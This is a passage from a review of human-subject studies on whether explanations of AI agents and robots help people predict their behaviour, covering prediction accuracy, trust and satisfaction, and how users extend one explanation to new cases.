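Guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The verbal explanations were significantly better than none, but their lead over the other two kinds could be due to chance. The average values came from the same pair of simulated paths as the verbal explanations, so if the verbal explanations really are better than the average values, the agent needs to tell people which objects matter as well as simulate the alternative.

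The group with verbal explanations made the best predictions and gave the highest average ratings for everything except trust.

The task was much easier than predicting a care robot's response to a fall, because there were only two possible actions and participants mainly had to learn which shape to avoid. The influence predictors are also separate from the policy they describe. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues used them to predict the agent's actions, the predictions were right 72% of the time, or 83% in places where at least one influence was fairly strong.

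### Better predictions or more confidence?

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, asked 29 people to predict the next move of an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Participants predicted once without an explanation and again after reading one. The researchers' method approximates the agent's policy with a decision tree and gives a language model the branch that leads to the current action, rather than simulating alternatives.

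The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with these explanations as with none. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 80% of the time. Explanations by a human expert did not lead to significantly different accuracy.

The odds were also about 14 times as high as with explanations from a language model given only a record of the agent's states and actions. Together, these ratios suggest that the record-based explanations were worse than no explanation. One likely reason is that the language model assumed the agent's goal was to rescue people as soon as possible. In a separate check of 20 ambiguous moves by agents that put exploring first, its explanations never identified the agents' strategy.

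Participants nevertheless showed no significant preference between the two kinds of explanation. Some said in interviews that an explanation didn't fit this agent's strategy but could be valid for a different one. Participants also couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained false statements.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured counterfactual simulatability with 28 people. Each participant read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering a question twice.

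When language models made the predictions instead, explanations raised their accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points on average. The comparison with people isn't exact, because the language models also read explanations by two other models. The difference is still a reason for caution about results like AXIS's, since explanations that help a language model a lot may help a person very little.

### Trust and satisfaction

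*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes two earlier experiments on AI decisions that reached opposite results. In one, counterfactual explanations raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve predictions compared with simpler methods. In the other, by Wang and Yin, they improved predictions but did not reliably raise confidence or trust.

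Researchers often measure trust but not prediction. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), 70 people watched an agent in a simple game fail to make coffee because someone had moved, removed or blocked an object. They all saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw, with each snapshot, a generated image of what the agent would have needed to see to take the right action.

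Those 37 people identified the cause of the failure 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others and about 6% for random guessing. They were also more satisfied, trusted the agent more and found the task less demanding. But nobody was asked to predict what the agent would do next. The researchers had deliberately trained it to cope with only one unchanging environment, so it isn't clear that people should have trusted it more.

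Researchers need to test whether people can predict an agent, not just ask them. Participants in *CausalXRL* (2026) gave an average rating of 4.00 to a statement that they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves. Hong and Roth's participants would presumably have given a high rating too.

Explanations that people find equally satisfying can also differ in ways that matter. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave an agent feedback and then saw how its behaviour had changed. Some saw the change on the board they had given feedback on, some on a board that brought out the contrast between old and new behaviour, and others on a random board. The three groups were about equally satisfied. But people who saw the contrast handed the task over to the agent most often, and only in this group did the agent's measured ability differ significantly between those who handed over and those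 who didn't.

Some explanations don't help users even with the case being explained. *ACTER* (2024) explained simulated car crashes by showing sequences of actions that would have avoided them, but the explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures.

Studies of household technology have focused on which explanations people prefer. The 17 participants in *From Facts to Foils* (2025) chose between explanations of a smart home's behaviour, and the 33 in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) rated how useful they found different explanations of a robot's behaviour. These choices and ratings don't show whether anyone could predict what the machine would do.

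### A live display or words?

In an early experiment, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017, *Improving Robot Transparency*) let people watch a small robot's decisions in real time as it searched a pen for humans. Its program had six goals ranked by priority, including protecting its motors, detecting humans and roaming. A screen showed these goals and highlighted whichever was active.

The researchers showed a video of the robot to 45 people online, and another 55 watched it at a science centre in Bristol. In each experiment about half the participants also saw the display. They then described what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher scored their accounts out of 6:

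| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Online video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Science centre | 1.89 | 3.52 |

Online, the display greatly improved people's accounts but hardly changed the share who said they understood the robot's objective (68% without it and 74% with it). At the science centre, that share rose from 50% to 89%. Many people who saw the display still had a poor idea of what the robot was doing. One participant with a science or technology background wondered whether it was mapping the area so it could throw something into a bucket.

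In a separate experiment, *The Muttering Robot* (Wortham and Rogers, 2017) tested a verbal explanation by having a robot announce its choices aloud as it acted. Understanding improved about as much as with Wortham and colleagues' display, so speech seems to be a reasonable alternative where a screen is impractical. Neither experiment included a what-if question, and the scores measured how well people explained behaviour they had watched.

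*A tale of two explanations* (2019) by Edmonds, Gao and colleagues compared displays with text, using a robot that had learned to open medicine bottles. Real-time displays of the robot's decisions raised trust more than a written summary did. But the summary appeared only after the robot had finished, as the researchers explain in Smithsonian Magazine, so the difference may be due to timing rather than the use of text. According to Cosmos, the researchers also had participants predict how the robot would handle unfamiliar bottles, and counted these predictions as a second measure of trust. Prediction is better measured separately from trust, because someone can correctly predict that a robot will fail.

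### From one fall to another

A user who hears one story about a fall will probably apply it to other falls. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people expect an AI to share their own beliefs, and that they extend an explanation to other cases based on how similar those cases seem. But cases that seem similar to a person can be very different for a robot. A user may think a fall in the kitchen is much like one in the living room, but the robot can't get over the step at the kitchen door.

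Hong and Roth's results fit this account. Many participants assumed that GPT-4 would answer the follow-up question as it had answered the first. This worked well when the change was small, such as "some" instead of "all", and people were right 82% of the time without an explanation. When the follow-up reversed an assumption in the original question, they were right only 36% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than guessing, and only 40% of the time with one. These questions, which had the form "If A is not B but C", are the most like what-if questions about a robot.

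Explanations helped participants when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but misled them when a convincing detail had no bearing on it. Hong and Roth describe a participant who read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

A test can easily miss that an explanation leaves out a condition. Suppose people have to predict what a care robot will do after each of a user's ten falls. In six, the user is silent and the robot phones her daughter. In the other four, she answers the robot and it doesn't phone. Someone who has heard only "I'd phone your daughter" may predict a call every time and get six right. Someone who has heard "I'd phone your daughter if you didn't answer" can get all ten right. If the researchers tested only the six silent falls, both people would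 score 100%.

A good set of test cases must include some where the agent acts differently from the run it narrated. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) used a careful design in which participants made eight predictions about an agent in a strategy game. For four of them, an explanation participants had already seen still applied, but with different values. For the other four, they had to combine parts of several explanations.

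In *RACCER* (2023), participants saw situations in which an agent would have acted differently, then predicted its actions in ten test situations without any explanations. They did better than people who had been shown examples from an older method. Because the experiment compared two methods of explanation, it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no explanation.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested whether people remember what they learn. She showed 39 people how two simulated robots moved around a grid, then asked them to predict the robots' paths in new layouts. Thirty of them took another test a day or so later. Before the tests, some participants also practised explaining their predictions, and others practised correcting a wrong path based on a common misconception. Neither kind of practice made a significant difference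 in either test, but with only 12 to 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Participants who reasoned about what the robot gained or lost by each route generally predicted better than those who copied earlier examples. Only two people mainly copied, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a robot should explain the trade-off behind its choice as well as describe the run.

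The experiments differ in how far they went beyond the case explained:

| Study | What participants had to work out | New case? |
|---|---|---|
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | The agent's direction in later episodes | Yes |
| Hong and Roth | Answers to follow-up questions | Yes |
| Narayan | Paths in new layouts | Yes |
| *RACCER* | Actions in ten test situations | Yes |
| *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* | The agent's next action | Yes, half needing a new combination of causes |
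| Edmonds and colleagues | Actions on unfamiliar bottles | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | The next move in the run explained | No |
| Singh and colleagues | The cause of the failure explained | No |
| Wortham and colleagues | The reasons for behaviour they had watched | No |

### What people think the robot believes

A user can also mispredict a robot because she thinks it understands her better than it does. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, distinguish beliefs about the world, such as that a ball is under the red cup, from second-order beliefs, which are about what someone believes or intends.

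In an online survey, 155 people watched a video in which a person tried to trick a Pepper robot by moving a ball from one cup to another while the robot looked away. 19% of the participants explained what the robot did next by saying it believed that the person was deceiving it. These participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that such beliefs can affect how people treat robots.

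Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots act mainly on beliefs about the world and have no working theory of mind, so people may overestimate what they can do. The usual methods for explaining learned policies can correct a user's mistake about where the robot thinks a ball is, but may not correct her mistake about what the robot thinks she is thinking.

A report of the robot's actions doesn't solve this either. Suppose the care robot says, "If you told me you were fine, I'd go back to the kitchen." A user who tends to hide her pain may assume that the robot would notice, and that it would leave only if she really was fine. The robot's answer is accurate but doesn't correct her assumption. To do that, the robot would have to add, "I'd take your word for it, because I can't tell when you're hiding an injury." To find out whether she had understood, researchers would need to ask her what the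 robot would do if she was hurt but said she was fine.
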